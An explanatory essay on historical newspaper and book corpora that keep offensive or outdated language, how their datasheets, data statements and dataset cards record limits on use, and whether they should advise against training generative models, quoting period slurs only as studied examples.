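# Corpora that keep offensive or outdated language, and when their documentation should advise against training generative models

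## Why some corpora keep offensive and outdated language

A corpus is a collection of texts assembled for study or for training models. Libraries and universities have built very large corpora from scanned newspapers and books, many of them old, that contain a good deal of racist, sexist and antiquated wording. Many makers deliberately keep such offensive, biased or antiquated wording, called retained language here, and it is often what historians want to study. People disagree about using the same corpora to train models that generate text. Some makers advise against it in their documentation, some ask for filtering first, and some attach only a notice about harmful language. Some researchers deliberately train such models on old text.

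### From scanned page to model

Most historical corpora begin as scanned pages, which optical character recognition (OCR) converts into machine-readable text with some errors. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) ran two OCR programs over 1,473,635 newspaper scans from the Boston Public Library, all from papers published between 1795 and 1930. The program that produced more text yielded 16.3 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. On one damaged notice about storage rooms, an older program called Tesseract turned "The Advertiser Office" into "I %e Advertiser Office". A newer program, itself a small AI model, got the sentence right by guessing the missing letters, but such guesses can also introduce wrong words. Both kinds of error can distort word counts.

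Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The training program hides part of a passage, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more probable. A generative model usually learns by predicting the next token, and it writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Phrases that often followed one another in the corpus therefore tend to follow one another in the model's output, unless later training changes this.

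An encoder turns a word or passage into a list of numbers rather than writing text, and similar passages get similar lists. People use these lists to sort articles by topic, find reprints of a story or search an archive by meaning. For *Living Machines* (2020), researchers further trained BERT, a widely used encoder, on nineteenth-century books from four successive periods, the earliest ending in 1850 and the latest in 1900. They then gave the four versions the same sentence with one word hidden and compared their guesses. Filling in the blank is about as close as BERT comes to writing, and the researchers used the guesses as evidence of how usage had changed.

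### What the retained language consists of

"Offensive language" covers several things that a corpus maker might well want to treat differently. The most obvious is abuse, which can be a slur or a hostile claim about a group. *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen, 2023) cites a dictionary database that defines the slur "coolie" as an offensive name for an unskilled Asian labourer. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Jews are born greedy", a hostile claim that contains no slur, so a search for bad words would miss it.

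It is uncertain how much outright abuse old newspapers contain. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, worked with American papers from 1770 to 1964 and hold that editorial restraint confined overt slurs mainly to rare direct quotations. They describe this pattern in the corpus but give no count. The corpus makers also chose not to transcribe advertisements, which included slaveholders' offers of people for sale, often in quite ordinary words.

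Other terms were neutral when the newspaper printed them but have since become offensive. Franzese and colleagues counted 12,160 occurrences of "retarded" in the same American papers, without checking which sense each writer meant. The word's older sense is "delayed" or "slowed", as in a harvest retarded by rain. They also warn that modern language models tend to treat a word that offends today as if it had always offended, so they hid the word itself from one model and showed it only the dictionary definitions. Outdated words also appear in names. Nesterov and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for "colored" and found it in 8,552 labels for archival records about soldiers of the American Civil War, including men of the "1st US Colored Infantry", a regiment that had no other name.

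A writer can also print an offensive phrase without endorsing it. Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them, and Gligorić and colleagues pair the claim about Jews with a reply that mentions the same words to counter them: "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". An abolitionist editor who reprinted a slaveholder's speech to attack it would also be mentioning the words, as would a reporter quoting them from a trial.

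Finally, some of the prejudiced wording comes from the catalogue. Archives write short descriptions, known as metadata, of what each item is and whom it concerns. In *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020) studied these descriptions at the University of Edinburgh. They note that the standard list of topics the archive uses, the Library of Congress subject headings, represents people outside heterosexual or binary norms as "deviations". Cargnelutti and colleagues explain that such wording lasts because cataloguers copy titles and descriptions from the people who created the material and reuse standard terms that may be decades old.

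Offensive and outdated language also spreads into databases that many programs use. Nesterov and colleagues found "Negro spirituals" as a main label in the Getty thesaurus, a reference vocabulary for museums, and "Half-breed" as one in Wikidata. Of 657 Wikidata entries whose main label appeared to contain a contentious term, only 21 had any indication that the term was contentious. The true number of unmarked cases is probably somewhat lower, because the automatic step that selected the relevant senses was right about 72% of the time in a hand-checked sample.

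Even in a catalogue, there is sometimes good reason to keep an outdated word. One heritage professional interviewed for *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) wanted descriptions to keep terms that trans people once used for themselves and that many now consider offensive, because those terms are part of trans history.

### What a filter would remove

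The makers of these corpora keep offensive and outdated language so that historians and linguists can measure how often people used a term, what other words they used alongside it, and how both changed over time. Dell, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *American Stories*, and Silcock and Dell (2023), in *A Massive Scale Semantic Similarity Dataset of Historical English*, decline to filter their newspaper corpora because filtering "would invalidate" their use for studying changes in meaning. Such studies depend on dividing a corpus by date. For *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025), researchers divided the books of Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into five equal parts covering 1750 to 1940. Filtering the text first can badly distort comparisons between such parts.

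Suppose that a derogatory term appears in 80 of every 1,000 newspaper articles in one decade, 40 in the next and 5 in the decade after that. A historian would see a steep decline and look for its cause. If a filter removed every article containing the term, the count would be zero in all three decades, and someone who had only the filtered corpus could not tell whether newspapers had stopped using the term or had never printed it.

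The filter also distorts other counts, because it has removed 8% of the articles from the first decade and 0.5% from the third. If the missing articles dealt mostly with strikes, for example, coverage of strikes will seem to grow over the period even if it stayed level. A real filter would be less thorough, because its word list would miss occurrences garbled by OCR, but a historian who searched for the correct spelling would miss them too.

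For example, in *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023), Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues studied how colonial newspapers in the Caribbean described people by race and by gender, and whether the two in combination had effects that neither had alone. They gathered 13,148 newspaper files containing about 5.9 million sentences, ran OCR on them and corrected simple errors, such as the long *s* of old print being read as *f* ("fince" for "since"). They compared three periods: 1751–1790, a time of wars and slave rebellions; 1791–1825, a time of revolutions; and 1826–1876, when slavery ended.

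Their first measure used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it. A word's gender score is its average similarity to a list of female words minus its average similarity to a list of male words. The researchers averaged these scores for each of two opposed sets of words, such as career words and family words. The difference between the two averages, divided by the spread of the scores, shows how strongly the newspapers tied one gender to one of the two ideas. Manual labour was associated more with women in the Caribbean papers, but more with men in embeddings trained on modern news. For race, the researchers had to compare the names of countries, because the papers seldom named non-white people and no list of common historical names was available.

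The second measure looked only at adjectives applied to people. A program found each person mentioned in the text, together with all the phrases that referred to that person, and sorted people by keyword into male or female and white or non-white. Borenstein and colleagues then computed the pointwise mutual information of each adjective *w* with each group *a*:

PMI(*a*, *w*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *w*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*w*)) ]

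The fraction compares how often the group and the adjective occur together with how often they would by chance. In an invented example, if women account for 10% of all descriptions and "pretty" for 2%, then 0.2% of descriptions would call a woman "pretty" by chance. If the actual share is 0.8%, the fraction is 4 and its logarithm is positive, meaning the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Subtracting the male score from the female one, and the white score from the non-white one, places each adjective on a plane with gender on one axis and race on the other.

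The main result was that familiar gender stereotypes appeared only for white people. White women were associated with "beautiful" and "pretty", white men with "brave" and "ingenious", and non-white men with "active" and "tall". "Elderly" was strongly associated with non-white women. The sample sentences give some idea of where these adjectives came from. One advertisement offers a "STRONG active NEGRO GIRL, about 24 Years of Age" for sale, and another seeks an elderly woman named Louisa, who had run away more than sixteen months earlier.

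The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin in places. Of the 601,468 people the program identified, only 8,525 counted as non-white, including 1,548 women. One of the researchers checked the labels by hand for just 56 people and found about 80% of them correct; many of the supposed women were ships. Colonists also wrote most of the papers, so the adjectives reflect how colonists saw other people, and we can learn little from them about how those people saw themselves.

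Still, the study would hardly have been possible with a filtered corpus. The keywords that identified a person as non-white included "negro", "colored" and "mulatto", which a filter might target. Dropping every article that contained them would remove many of the non-white people from the data, including Louisa, whose notice was one of those that did give a name. Deleting only the words would be worse in a way, because the program counted people as white unless a keyword marked them as non-white. Louisa would have stayed in the corpus as an elderly white woman.

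Curators can mark such terms without removing them. Cargnelutti and colleagues searched their newspapers for words from existing lists on race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship, and recorded the matches to help researchers. They sensibly warn against inferring the nature of a text from a match alone, since many of these words were once neutral or appear only in quotation.

A historian reads the notice about Louisa as evidence about the person who placed it and the society that printed it. A generative model pretrained on thousands of such notices learns from them how English sentences continue, and it may produce something similar for a user who asked about something else. Text that is useful to the historian may therefore be unwelcome in a model's output, and the makers of the corpus have to decide what to tell people who want to train a generative model on it.

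## Where datasheets, data statements and dataset cards record limits on use

A corpus maker who wants to advise against training generative models has to put that advice where developers will find it, usually in the corpus's documentation. Several groups have designed templates for this documentation, some of which include a direct question about unsuitable uses. With others, readers have to infer the limits from a description of the text.

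A use restriction is a statement that people should not (as advice) or may not (as a binding term) use a dataset in a given way. A content notice mentions that a collection contains harmful or outdated language but gives no advice on particular uses. The exact wording of a template matters because a dataset's maker can easily write a content notice and think that is enough.

### Datasheets

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that datasets should have them too. Their datasheet is a fixed list of questions that the dataset's makers answer in prose. The questions cover seven stages: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance.

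In the composition section of a datasheet, dataset makers state whether the dataset contains anything that, "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening", or might otherwise cause anxiety. This question is about people viewing the data, so the maker of a newspaper corpus could truthfully answer yes and give a content notice about slurs in the papers, without mentioning models.

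Under the questions about uses, makers explain whether anything about the contents or preparation of the dataset "might impact future uses", with stereotyping and legal risk among the examples of harm. They also suggest how users could reduce the harm, so a maker who wants developers to filter the text first would recommend it here. Advice against generative training belongs in the answer to the next question, "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

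Binding terms go in a datasheet's distribution section, where the dataset's makers reproduce the licence or terms of use and any restrictions that third parties have placed on the data. Advice in the "uses" section does not normally change the licence, so makers can advise against a use that the licence permits.

Gebru and colleagues refined these questions over about two years, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The "uses" section was a result of those trials. An earlier draft put legal and ethical questions in a separate section, but the teams were more likely to answer such questions when they were spread among the other sections. The researchers also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

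A datasheet can leave limits on use unclear. In the datasheet for *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about satellite and aerial images, the answer on future uses is "No" and the answer on tasks to avoid is "N/A". Gebru and colleagues tell makers to skip questions that do not apply, so "N/A" could mean that the makers found no unsuitable tasks or that they gave the question little thought.

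The datasheet for *AMPLIFAI* (2026), a collection of liver scans, also answers "No" to the question about future uses, although that question explicitly covers risks and harms. A developer who read only that answer would miss the limits in the next one: the scans are for personal, non-commercial research only, the US drug regulator has not approved them for clinical use, and users must not diagnose patients or try to identify anyone.

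### Data statements

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 specifically for language datasets. They worried about developers who take language from one population and use it to build technology for another. A data statement therefore records whose language a dataset contains and how it came to be there. The main fields in the original version are:

- curation rationale: which texts the makers chose, and why;
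- language variety: the language and dialect;
- speaker and annotator demographics: who wrote or spoke the words, and who labelled them;
- speech situation: when, where and for whom people produced the text;
- text characteristics: genre and topic;
- recording quality, for audio and video.

There is also a field for other information, and an appendix for the statements of any earlier datasets from which the makers drew.

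None of these fields covers unsuitable uses, so readers have to infer them. For example, a data statement for the Caribbean newspapers that Borenstein and colleagues studied would record under speaker demographics that most of the writers were colonists. The speech situation would give the dates, 1751 to 1876, and the text characteristics would include advertisements offering enslaved people for sale. A careful developer could conclude that a model trained on these papers would tend to describe people the way colonists did, but someone who only needed several million sentences of English might not think about it.

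The same facts that make the papers unsuitable for a customer-service chatbot would make them attractive to a historian who wanted a model of colonial prose. A data statement gives both the chatbot developer and the historian good information, but unless the makers add advice under "other", even a careful reader would not learn whether the makers object to generative training.

Later versions leave more room for such advice. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) revised the template with help from a workshop for people who work with language data, and version 2 has a separate field for limitations. Version 3, in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024), builds on McMillan-Major's doctoral work on what dataset documentation can learn from Deaf and Indigenous communities. Bender announced the guide as an aid for planning data collection as well as for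 writing data statements. Planning could matter for old newspapers too, since a library that considers generative training before release can still prepare a filtered copy alongside the full one.

### Templates for libraries and archives

Digitised collections have some limits that a general template can miss. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (Lee, 2022) gives the example of microfilm, which many libraries used to copy newspapers before digital scanning. Microfilming can distort darker skin tones so badly that a photograph loses its detail. A photograph of the writer W. E. B. Du Bois had appeared on four newspaper pages, but an image-matching program given one copy failed to find the others, which no one could have predicted from the papers' dates and titles alone.

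Lee's checklist has many questions about who selected the material, who scanned it and with what equipment. Another question, "Does this dataset pertain to a difficult history?", is especially relevant to retained language. If it does, the project team describes its extra precautions. Lee took several questions about contents from Gebru and colleagues, but not the one about tasks to avoid. The closest equivalent is in the part on the machine learning model, where the team lists the model's intended uses and how people could misuse it, deliberately or by accident.

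This works well when one team both prepares a collection and trains the model, as Lee did for Newspaper Navigator, a tool for searching the pictures in 16 million newspaper pages. It works less well for a library that releases text but has no part in the models others train on it. The library cannot describe the misuse of a model that does not yet exist, but it could easily name a kind of model it would rather people did not build.

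In *Datasheets for Digital Cultural Heritage Datasets* (2023), Alkemade and colleagues adapted the datasheet for heritage institutions. They point out that heritage datasets often result from several layers of selection, and that nobody assembled them as statistical samples. Their template therefore covers selection criteria, digitisation and versions. A developer could use a completed datasheet to judge, for example, whether a newspaper corpus leans heavily towards one region or political party.

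Heritage institutions also tend to favour open licences, which leave little room for binding restrictions. *A Checklist to Publish Collections as Data in GLAM Institutions* (Candela, Gabriëls and colleagues, 2023) makes eleven recommendations for galleries, libraries, archives and museums. The first is a licence that allows reuse "without restrictions", such as CC0, under which the owner gives up its rights as far as the law allows, or CC BY, under which users need only credit the source. Other items call for documentation and terms of use. A library that follows the checklist can still advise against generative training in its documentation, but terms of use that prohibited it would contradict the first item. If the newspapers are out of copyright, a copyright licence can restrict little anyway.

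Many institutions seem to find these choices difficult. Candela and colleagues surveyed people at heritage and research institutions in October 2022 and received 43 responses, 26 of them from the United States. More than half of the respondents had little experience preparing collections for computational use, and licensing and usage restrictions were among the main problems they reported. The sample is small, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to respond.

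### Limits that software can read

A developer who builds a training corpus from hundreds of datasets is unlikely to read every datasheet. It would help if a program could find the use restrictions and set the affected datasets aside for a person to check.

Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models, displays a description page called a dataset card with each dataset. The card has a short block of metadata for software, followed by prose. Makers can list suitable tasks, such as text generation, in the metadata, and visitors can search by task. The metadata has no field for unsuitable tasks, so makers describe those in the prose, where the newer template has an "Out-of-Scope Use" heading. Makers can present a restriction more forcefully by requiring visitors to accept stated terms before downloading the dataset.

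Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers more of this in metadata. It describes a dataset in a structured file that different programs can read, and an additional vocabulary covers responsible AI. In version 1.0 of that vocabulary, published in 2024, the most useful field here is `rai:dataLimitations`, whose definition includes uses that the makers do not recommend. The field `rai:dataUseCases` is for recommended uses, `rai:dataBiases` for known biases and `rai:dataSocialImpact` for possible effects on society. A newspaper archive could write:

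`"rai:dataLimitations": "Not recommended for training generative models."`

A program can reliably find this sentence because the field always has the same name, but interpreting it is harder because the value is ordinary text. Another archive might write "unsuitable for chatbots" or "for historical research only", and a simple keyword search would miss one or the other. A language model could probably sort most such sentences correctly, but someone would have to decide how to treat the ambiguous ones. If the field held a choice from a fixed list, such as "generative training: advised against", a program could filter datasets without interpreting text. However, a fixed list would lose nuance, for instance where a maker objects to public chatbots but not to research models.

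The project *data-sheets-schema* similarly turns the questions of Gebru and colleagues into a structured form that software can process. Gebru and colleagues insist that makers should not automate writing a datasheet, because they want people to reflect on their answers. A structured form is compatible with that as long as a person still writes the answers.

The table compares the templates by where a maker could place advice against generative training.

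| Template | Place for the advice | Direct question or field on unsuitable uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Uses; binding terms go under distribution | Yes |
| Data statement, version 1 | Other information | No |
| Data statement, version 2 | Limitations | No, but limitations have their own field |
| Lee's checklist | Precautions for a difficult history | Only for misuse of the model |
| Checklist by Candela and colleagues | Documentation or terms of use | No |
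| Hugging Face card, older template | Other known limitations | No |
| Hugging Face card, newer template | Out-of-scope use | Yes |
| Croissant responsible-AI vocabulary, 1.0 | `rai:dataLimitations` | Yes, within the definition of the field |

### How often people complete the fields

A field for use restrictions helps only if dataset makers fill it in. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 dataset repositories on Hugging Face as of March 16, 2023. Only 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with any content. Another 6,578 had an empty card file, and the rest had no card.

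Coverage is better when measured by downloads, since datasets with some documentation accounted for 95.0% of the total. Popular datasets also had fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had content in all five sections of the template that Hugging Face then recommended, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or makers may take more trouble over datasets that many people already use. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

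Even the popular cards contained little about limits. The template had a section called "Considerations for Using the Data", with parts for social impact, biases and other known limitations. In the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, this section made up only 2.1% of the text, while the general description and the account of the file structure made up nearly 70%. When makers completed the section, they wrote about 98 words on average, which is enough for a use restriction. Yang and colleagues reproduce a sample sentence stating that "The social biases of the time in terms of race, sex, gender, etc." might appear in the dataset. That description could fit almost any old newspaper, and by itself it is a content notice, because it gives no advice on using the text.

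These figures are more than three years old, and the number of datasets was doubling about every 18 weeks when Yang and colleagues collected them. They also come from the older template, which had no heading for out-of-scope use. They show how little makers wrote about limitations in general, but not how many have used the newer heading to advise against anything.

Some historical newspaper collections have cards that use the newer template. BigLAM, a volunteer group, repackages collections from libraries, archives and museums for machine learning. One of its largest text collections, *Europeana Newspapers*, comes from Europeana, a European platform for digital heritage. According to its card, the collection has about 32 billion tokens, roughly twice as many as the Boston newspapers that Cargnelutti and colleagues processed. The metadata lists text generation as the task.

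In a stored copy of that card, most of the template was still blank. The title was "Dataset Card for Dataset Name", and the fields for the licence, out-of-scope use, sensitive information and bias all contained the placeholder "More Information Needed". The recommendations section had a stock sentence saying that users should know about the dataset's risks and biases, but it didn't describe any. The sample code for choosing languages was also faulty. It filtered files only by date, so it returned every language regardless of which one the user requested.

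A developer searching Hugging Face for text-generation data could therefore have found the collection by its task label and learned nothing from the card about offensive language. The label may not have been a recommendation, because Hugging Face files all kinds of language modelling under text generation. BigLAM described the documentation as work in progress and updated the repository on May 2, 2025, so it may have completed some of the fields since that copy was stored. The incomplete card belonged to one of BigLAM's more popular datasets. A later list shows about 1,600 downloads for the newspapers, more than for any of the other 29 datasets on the same page.

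The documentation for the Luxembourg national library's historical newspapers has a similar gap. Hugging Face's *bnl_newspapers* page lists text generation among the tasks, but the card's section on supported tasks contains only the placeholder. The makers did state a licence, CC0, which places no restriction on generative training.

The card for a collection of British Library newspapers from 1800 to 1870 is much more informative. It explains that the selection favoured newspapers in poor physical condition, which may have led to more OCR errors. A developer could respond by checking a sample of pages before training. The same contributor worked on this card and the Europeana one, so the difference probably reflects the information and time available more than anyone's attitude to documentation.

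Volunteers who repackage a collection may not know how a library chose its newspapers or its views on generative training. Gebru and colleagues had the same difficulty when they wrote a sample datasheet for someone else's dataset, and answered some questions by saying they did not know. BigLAM, which describes its day-to-day maintenance as "light-touch", now encourages institutions to publish datasets under their own names on Hugging Face, partly because this makes clear who has authority over the data.

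## The case for advising against generative training

Melissa Dell's research group at Harvard published and documented its newspaper datasets under its own name. In the papers on two of them, HEADLINES and American Stories, the group recommends against training generative models on the text and explains why. Some of its other statements about the same data appear to conflict with this recommendation, so exactly what the group advises against is not obvious.

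### The two datasets

Silcock and Dell built HEADLINES from the front pages of local American newspapers printed between 1920 and 1989. About half of the articles in such papers came from newswires, agencies like the Associated Press that sent the same story to many papers. Each paper wrote its own headline, so two headlines for one story usually mean roughly the same thing. HEADLINES has 34.9 million headlines in about 6 million groups, one for each story. Pairing each headline with every other in its group gives nearly 394 million pairs.

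The headline pairs are for training encoders. Contrastive training adjusts an encoder until it gives similar lists of numbers to two headlines for the same story and dissimilar lists to headlines for different stories. The headlines average fewer than ten words, so few people would choose them to teach a model to write, and users lose little if the documentation advises against it.

Following the advice would mean giving up more with American Stories. Dell and colleagues built the dataset from nearly 20 million scans in Chronicling America, the Library of Congress's free newspaper collection. The Library's own text often mixes neighbouring articles and advertisements, so the researchers trained software to find each article on the page before transcribing it. The resulting 65.6 billion tokens are mostly continuous prose and all out of copyright, which is what a developer short of training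 text would want.

### The argument

Dell and colleagues make their case in a single paragraph on limitations, and Silcock and Dell reach the same recommendation for HEADLINES. In steps, the argument is:

1. The corpus contains antiquated and offensive language that reflects the biases of its time.
2. Filtering out this language would ruin the corpus for studying historical contexts and changes in meaning, so the makers keep it.
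3. A corpus that keeps such language is less suitable for tasks that require text to meet current cultural standards and use words in their current senses.
4. Training a generative model is a task of that kind.
5. People should therefore not train generative models on the corpus.

The group states every step of its argument except the fourth, which is that a generative model needs training text that meets current standards. The conclusion depends mainly on that step. Few people would deny that old newspapers contain offensive language, or that it is out of place in text that has to meet present-day standards. The point about filtering explains why the group left the language in, but the conclusion would follow without it.

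That claim depends on a prediction that a model trained on the newspapers will write somewhat like them, and on an assumption that people who read its output want present-day language. Discover magazine made the prediction explicit in its coverage of American Stories, warning that a generative model might take on the same biases. Both the prediction and the assumption seem reasonable for a chatbot that helps with homework, but the assumption is wrong for anyone who wants a model that writes period prose.

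The argument applies to changes in meaning as well as to offensive language. A model that learned the word "wireless" from papers of the 1920s would tend to use it to mean a radio, which could confuse someone who asked for help with a home network.

The conclusion is also stronger than the reasoning supports. If old newspapers are "less suited" to a task than modern text, a developer who has to choose should take the modern text, but many developers would want both. All of American Stories would make up only about 0.7% of a training mix of ten trillion tokens, and the group does not discuss whether its advice applies to so small a share.

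Scanning errors are another reason for caution, since developers are unlikely to want a model to learn them, although Dell and colleagues do not base their recommendation on them. Immediately after the recommendation, they add that American Stories is a poor fit for tasks that need completely clean text. On ten pages that students had transcribed by hand, the software got about 5% of characters wrong, and it confused commas and full stops especially often. HEADLINES relied on an older OCR program, and some of its headlines are barely recognisable. One from Kansas, about a general who joined the Bolsheviks, reads "Meknan Turns Lolenevict".

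### How the advice varies

A year later, the group released a third dataset, *Newswire* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2024), which contains one copy each of 2.7 million wire stories from 1878 to 1977. Newspapers had printed these stories about 32 million times in all.

The group wrote a paper and a datasheet for each dataset. There are also dataset cards, including Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the American Stories dataset* and the card on its *headlines semantic similarity* page. Silcock, Arora and colleagues prepared slides for a conference talk on *Newswire*. The table compares the group's recommendations in each source.

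| Dataset | Place | Position on training |
|---|---|---|
| HEADLINES | Limitations section | Against training generative models |
| HEADLINES | Datasheet | Intended uses only |
| HEADLINES | Dataset card | No advice; notice about racism, sexism and homophobia |
| American Stories | Abstract and applications section | In favour of pretraining a large language model |
| American Stories | Limitations section | Against training generative models, but in favour of a "historically-oriented language model" |
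| American Stories | Datasheet | Caution about generative training "without additional filtering" |
| American Stories | Dataset card | In favour of pretraining a large language model; notice about harmful content |
| Newswire | Abstract and introduction | In favour of training language models |
| Newswire | Limitations section | In favour of training language models; notice about offensive content |
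| Newswire | Datasheet | Same caution as for American Stories |
| Newswire | Conference slides | Language model training first in the list of applications |

The conflict is sharpest in American Stories. In the abstract, Dell and colleagues propose pretraining a large language model on the text to give it a better understanding of historical English and "historical world knowledge". In the applications section, they suggest continuing to pretrain existing large models. They recommend against generative training only at the end of the main text, and two sentences later they list a "historically-oriented language model" among the good uses.

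People who find the dataset on Hugging Face see the encouragement to pretrain on it but not the recommendation. The Hugging Face card repeats the pretraining proposal in its summary and under "Social Impact of Dataset". Its only statement on bias is a content notice that mentions "potentially harmful content" and factual errors. The metadata on Dell Research Harvard's *AmericanStories* page lists text generation as a task and includes the tag "large language modeling".

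The HEADLINES datasheet has a different problem, in that it lists suitable uses under the question about tasks to avoid. Silcock and Dell write there that the dataset "is intended for training semantic similarity models" and for studying how meaning varies across space and time. This leaves readers to guess that all other uses are unwelcome, which cannot be right, because they also recommend HEADLINES in the paper for sorting archival documents by topic. A developer who consulted only the datasheet would not learn that Silcock and Dell object to generative training.

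The datasheet for American Stories addresses generative training, but more mildly than the paper. In it, Dell and colleagues urge caution about training on unfiltered text, because it has "content that many would consider toxic". A developer could be cautious and still train on the text, and filtering it first would apparently meet the condition. The datasheet may be older than the paper's final version. It describes version 0.1.0, which had 402 million regions of text and images and covered about 40% of the collection, while the paper reports 1.14 billion regions. The group may have strengthened its advice later without updating the datasheet.

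The same sentence appears word for word in the *Newswire* datasheet, but this is fairly weak evidence of what the group thought in 2024, because Silcock and colleagues seem to have copied several answers without adapting them. One answer places the offensive content in "the headlines", although the dataset consists of articles. Another attributes the text partly to columnists, although the researchers had used a classifier to remove columnists' work.

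The *Newswire* paper is probably a better guide, and it does not advise against generative training. Silcock and colleagues open with the prospect that developers will run out of modern text and turn to the past for more. They still choose not to filter the corpus, and they acknowledge that readers may find some of the content offensive. But they count the old cultural norms in the text as a benefit, because these widen the range of cultural contexts that a language model could encounter. *American Stories* gives the distance between those norms and present ones as the reason not to train generative models on its text.

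### Ways to reconcile the statements

Perhaps the group objects only to general assistants, meaning chatbots that answer all kinds of questions for the public. A historical model would then be acceptable because its users want the language of the period. This reading fits the limitations paragraph in American Stories very well. The stated reason concerns current standards, which a historical model doesn't have to meet, and the endorsement of a historically oriented model no longer contradicts the recommendation. The reading is also consistent with the proposal to continue pretraining an existing model, if the developer wants a specialist in older English and not a better chatbot.

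However, it doesn't fit *Newswire*, which mentions "a purely historical language model" as only one possibility, alongside tuning existing models, and presents old news as a supplement to the modern web text that general models use. The reasons for language model training in Silcock and colleagues' slides include additional historical information and a lower risk of copyright claims, both of which any developer of a general assistant could want.

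Another possibility is that the recommendation applies to the text as released, and that the proposals for pretraining are meant for filtered text. The datasheets support this, since they caution against training "without additional filtering". But in the abstract and applications section of American Stories, Dell and colleagues propose training on the dataset and don't mention a filter. In the limitations section, they advise against generative training and make no exception for filtered text. They also don't recommend a filter in the datasheet, even though the template includes a question about what users could do to reduce harm.

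Choosing a filter would be difficult. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), which presents a filter for openly licensed and public-domain text, argues that the best existing methods are often impractical or unsuitable for such material. Filtering would also suit a historical model poorly, because its users would want the original wording.

The contradiction might also come from the term "language model". Most people now take it to mean a model that generates text, but researchers have long used it for encoders too. Silcock and Dell call an encoder a language model when they describe how their software joins the parts of an article. They also cite work on BERT-style encoders for historical English as examples of adapting "large language models" to old text. If Dell and colleagues had encoders in mind, their proposal to give a model a better "understanding" of historical English would be consistent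 with advice against training generative models.

This works for some of the sentences in *American Stories*, but again not for *Newswire*. Silcock and colleagues explain that removing duplicates makes the dataset more useful for training language models, because generative models are far more likely to repeat text that occurs many times in their training data. They therefore probably expected some people to train generative models on it.

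Duplicates could justify treating the datasets differently. American Stories keeps every reprint, while Newswire keeps one copy of each story. A hostile wire story that forty papers carried could therefore appear forty times in American Stories, and a model trained on it would be more likely to reproduce the story. The group does not give this as a reason for softening its advice, but a developer who trained on American Stories would do well to remove the duplicates first.

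*American Stories* makes the most sense if read as advising against training general-purpose chatbots on the unfiltered text, while accepting its use for historical models, encoders and search tools. Readers have to assemble this advice from several places, and it fits poorly with the unqualified proposals for pretraining. By the time of *Newswire*, the group seems to have largely dropped the objection, perhaps because it had changed its mind or because it judged wire copy to be milder than local news. It does not explain the change or the sentence that remains in the datasheet.

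### Whether "generative" is the right line

Encoders learn from the same sentences as generative models, although advice against generative training implies that other kinds of model are less of a concern. The Hugging Face page shows a pair of Indiana headlines from November 27, 1920, about a mob that took a Black prisoner from the jail at Seymour and beat him. Both call him a "Negro", and one adds that he was being held for assault. An encoder trained on the pair correctly learns that the headlines are about the same event. But if newspapers gave a suspect's race mostly when the suspect was Black, an encoder trained on many such headlines could also learn to associate Black people with assault.

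Errors in the data can create associations that no newspaper intended. On the same page, 18 headlines in a group of 19 from October 1920 concern a Ukrainian commander who joined the Bolsheviks. The other, from Nebraska, reads "Says Jap Problem in United States Becoming Worse". The software had apparently matched it to the wrong article. Of the 171 possible pairs in the group, 18 include the Nebraska headline and would train an encoder to treat hostility to Japanese immigrants and the Russian civil war as the same subject. One bad group would hardly matter among six million, but the example shows that training an encoder does not make the wording harmless.

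Prejudice in an encoder can also be harder to notice. Someone insulted by a chatbot can see the sentence and complain. But if a company ranks job applications with an encoder that learned from old newspapers to associate women with housework, a rejected applicant would see only the rejection. This could do more harm than an offensive sentence, yet the recommendation against generative training would not cover it. The group's reason for the recommendation would still apply, since hiring clearly has to meet current standards.

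Search tools display the old wording directly. But the group recommends adding American Stories to the database of a retrieval-augmented language model, which finds relevant passages and gives them to a generative model to use in its answer. The generative model has not trained on the newspapers, so the advice against generative training does not strictly apply. The model may still repeat an editor's prejudice in its own words, though, and a user would not much care whether the prejudice came from training or from a retrieved passage.

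The best defence of the line is that training a generative model separates words from their source. Each article in American Stories comes with the newspaper's name and the date, and each headline in HEADLINES with a date and a state. Someone who finds the Seymour headlines through a search can see that Indiana papers printed them in 1920. A generative model trained on them could write something similar about a crime today, with no date or newspaper to show readers where the language came from. The chatbot would be using the newspaper's words rather than mentioning them as a search tool does, a distinction Gligorić and colleagues apply to counterspeech.

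Keeping the source separate from the model also makes mistakes easier to correct. A librarian can remove an article from a search database or attach a note to it, and the next search will reflect the change. Removing an article's influence from a trained model is much harder and may require retraining. This favours retrieval even when a generative model writes the final answer, as long as the answer names the newspapers it draws on.

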